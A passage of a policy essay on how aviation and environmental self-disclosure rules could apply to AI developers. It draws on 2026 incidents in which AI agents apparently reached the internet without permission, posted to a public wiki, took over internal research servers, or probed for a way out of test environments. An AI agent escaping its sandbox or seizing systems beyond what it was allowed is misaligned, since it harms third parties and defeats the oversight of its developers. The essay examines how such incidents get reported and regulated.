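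OpenAI would also have missed both programmes' deadlines. It notified the Australian government at least 29 days after recording the breach of the Medicare portal, more than a week past the EPA's 21-day deadline and at least four weeks past the FAA's 24-hour one. Neither programme requires a company to be certain that a violation occurred before it gives notice. If the FAA later finds that there was no violation, it closes the case.

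Anthropic's first three incidents fit the EPA's terms better, because the company found them itself and disclosed them within a week. Its search of its own records would probably count as an audit, which would qualify Anthropic for the full reduction if it met the other conditions. The FAA's deadline would have been harder to meet, because Anthropic took about three days to notify the affected organisations, although it may have told an authority sooner.

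Google and OpenAI would have had a weaker claim to credit for self-reporting the Gemini and DseWiki incidents, which outsiders publicized before the companies confirmed them. The rule against rewarding late confessions is sensible, but its effect depends on how likely outsiders are to find an incident. Volunteers may notice a message on a public wiki, but they can see almost nothing when an agent takes over a company's internal research servers. Authorities most need self-reports for incidents like the server takeover.

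Few AI authorities could handle the work that follows a disclosure. The FAA assigns an inspector to examine the root cause, negotiate changes to the proposed fix and check that the company has carried it out. California's single science adviser could hardly do all this, and UK AISI has the expertise but no penalties to waive. An authority with too few staff might accept a developer's fix on trust, and so be as lenient as the FAA with much less supervision.

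Regulators would also find it hard to handle repeat incidents. The FAA can refuse further disclosures from a company whose violations repeatedly have a similar root cause, and the EPA generally gives no credit for reporting a closely related violation at the same facility within three years. These limits stop a company from relying on disclosure to avoid penalties for the same problem again and again. But AI agents can reach the internet without permission in many ways, and a regulator would need to decide whether each new way has the same root cause as earlier ones. If it defined root causes too broadly, a developer would have no reason to report after the first incident.

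### Protecting developers who report

Australia's rapid review proposed exploring legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, while the EU's Code of Practice provides only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither specifies what a developer would have to do to qualify for protection. The aviation and environmental rules are most useful on this question.

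One objection to protecting companies that report themselves is that it excuses negligence, and Kaplow and Shavell's model gives this objection some support. If the fine for a reported violation is zero, a company can avoid punishment by confessing every time, so fines give it no reason to take precautions. A developer might run a risky test in a poorly sealed environment, knowing that if an agent escaped and harmed someone, the developer could avoid a fine by reporting the escape promptly.

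The older programmes reduce this problem by excluding some conduct from protection. The FAA does not protect reckless conduct, which it defines as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. Under that standard, OpenAI might have received protection for the first unauthorised message board its staff found, but the decision to let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June would have been harder to defend.

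However, exclusions make protection less certain. A company's lawyers may advise silence if they fear that the regulator will call the conduct reckless and then use the report as evidence, as the FAA can. A regulator could reduce that fear by publishing examples of what it considers reckless, or by promising not to use a prompt first notice against the company. Under such a promise, it could still gather the same facts elsewhere and use them to punish serious negligence.

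It is harder to decide how to treat ordinary carelessness. Some of the 2026 incidents resulted from a misunderstanding about whether a test environment had internet access, which is careless but probably not reckless. It seems reasonable to forgive the first such mistake in exchange for learning about it, provided that the developer fixes the cause and an official checks the fix. The case for forgiving a second mistake of the same kind is much weaker. A developer should also have to repay whatever it saved by skipping precautions, as under the EPA's policy, although that sum would be difficult to calculate when skipping them only sped up research by a few weeks.

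Victims can still claim compensation from a company that is protected from a regulator's penalties. Cruise's settlement with the injured pedestrian was separate from its fines, and a law on AI incidents could also keep the two separate. Developers would then still have a financial reason to secure their tests, but also a reason to stay silent about an intrusion that the victim had not noticed, so the law would need a substantial penalty for concealment.

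Generous protection is easiest to justify for near misses, because nobody has been harmed and an authority is unlikely to hear about the event any other way (*p* in the model is close to zero). Even a small fine for reporting would therefore discourage reports. A developer that found an agent looking for a way out of its test environment could report it without penalty, and the authority could warn others that use the same software.

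Under both programmes, a company can lose its credit if the authority hears about the violation first. A worker's tip could therefore put the employer's protection at risk, giving managers another reason to discourage tips. The FAA makes an exception when it learns of a violation through a separate safety programme for employee reports, and can still accept the company's disclosure. The AI Office, which opened a confidential channel for workers in August, would need a similar exception if the EU introduced self-reporting credit.

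The FAA's confidentiality would be a riskier feature to copy. Companies are more willing to describe a weakness if competitors, journalists and attackers can't read about it. But Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had told a regulator in confidence and the regulator hadn't shared the report, Anthropic might not have looked for the three intrusions it found the next day. A protected reporting system would need to warn other developers quickly, even if it kept the company's name and the details of the attack secret.
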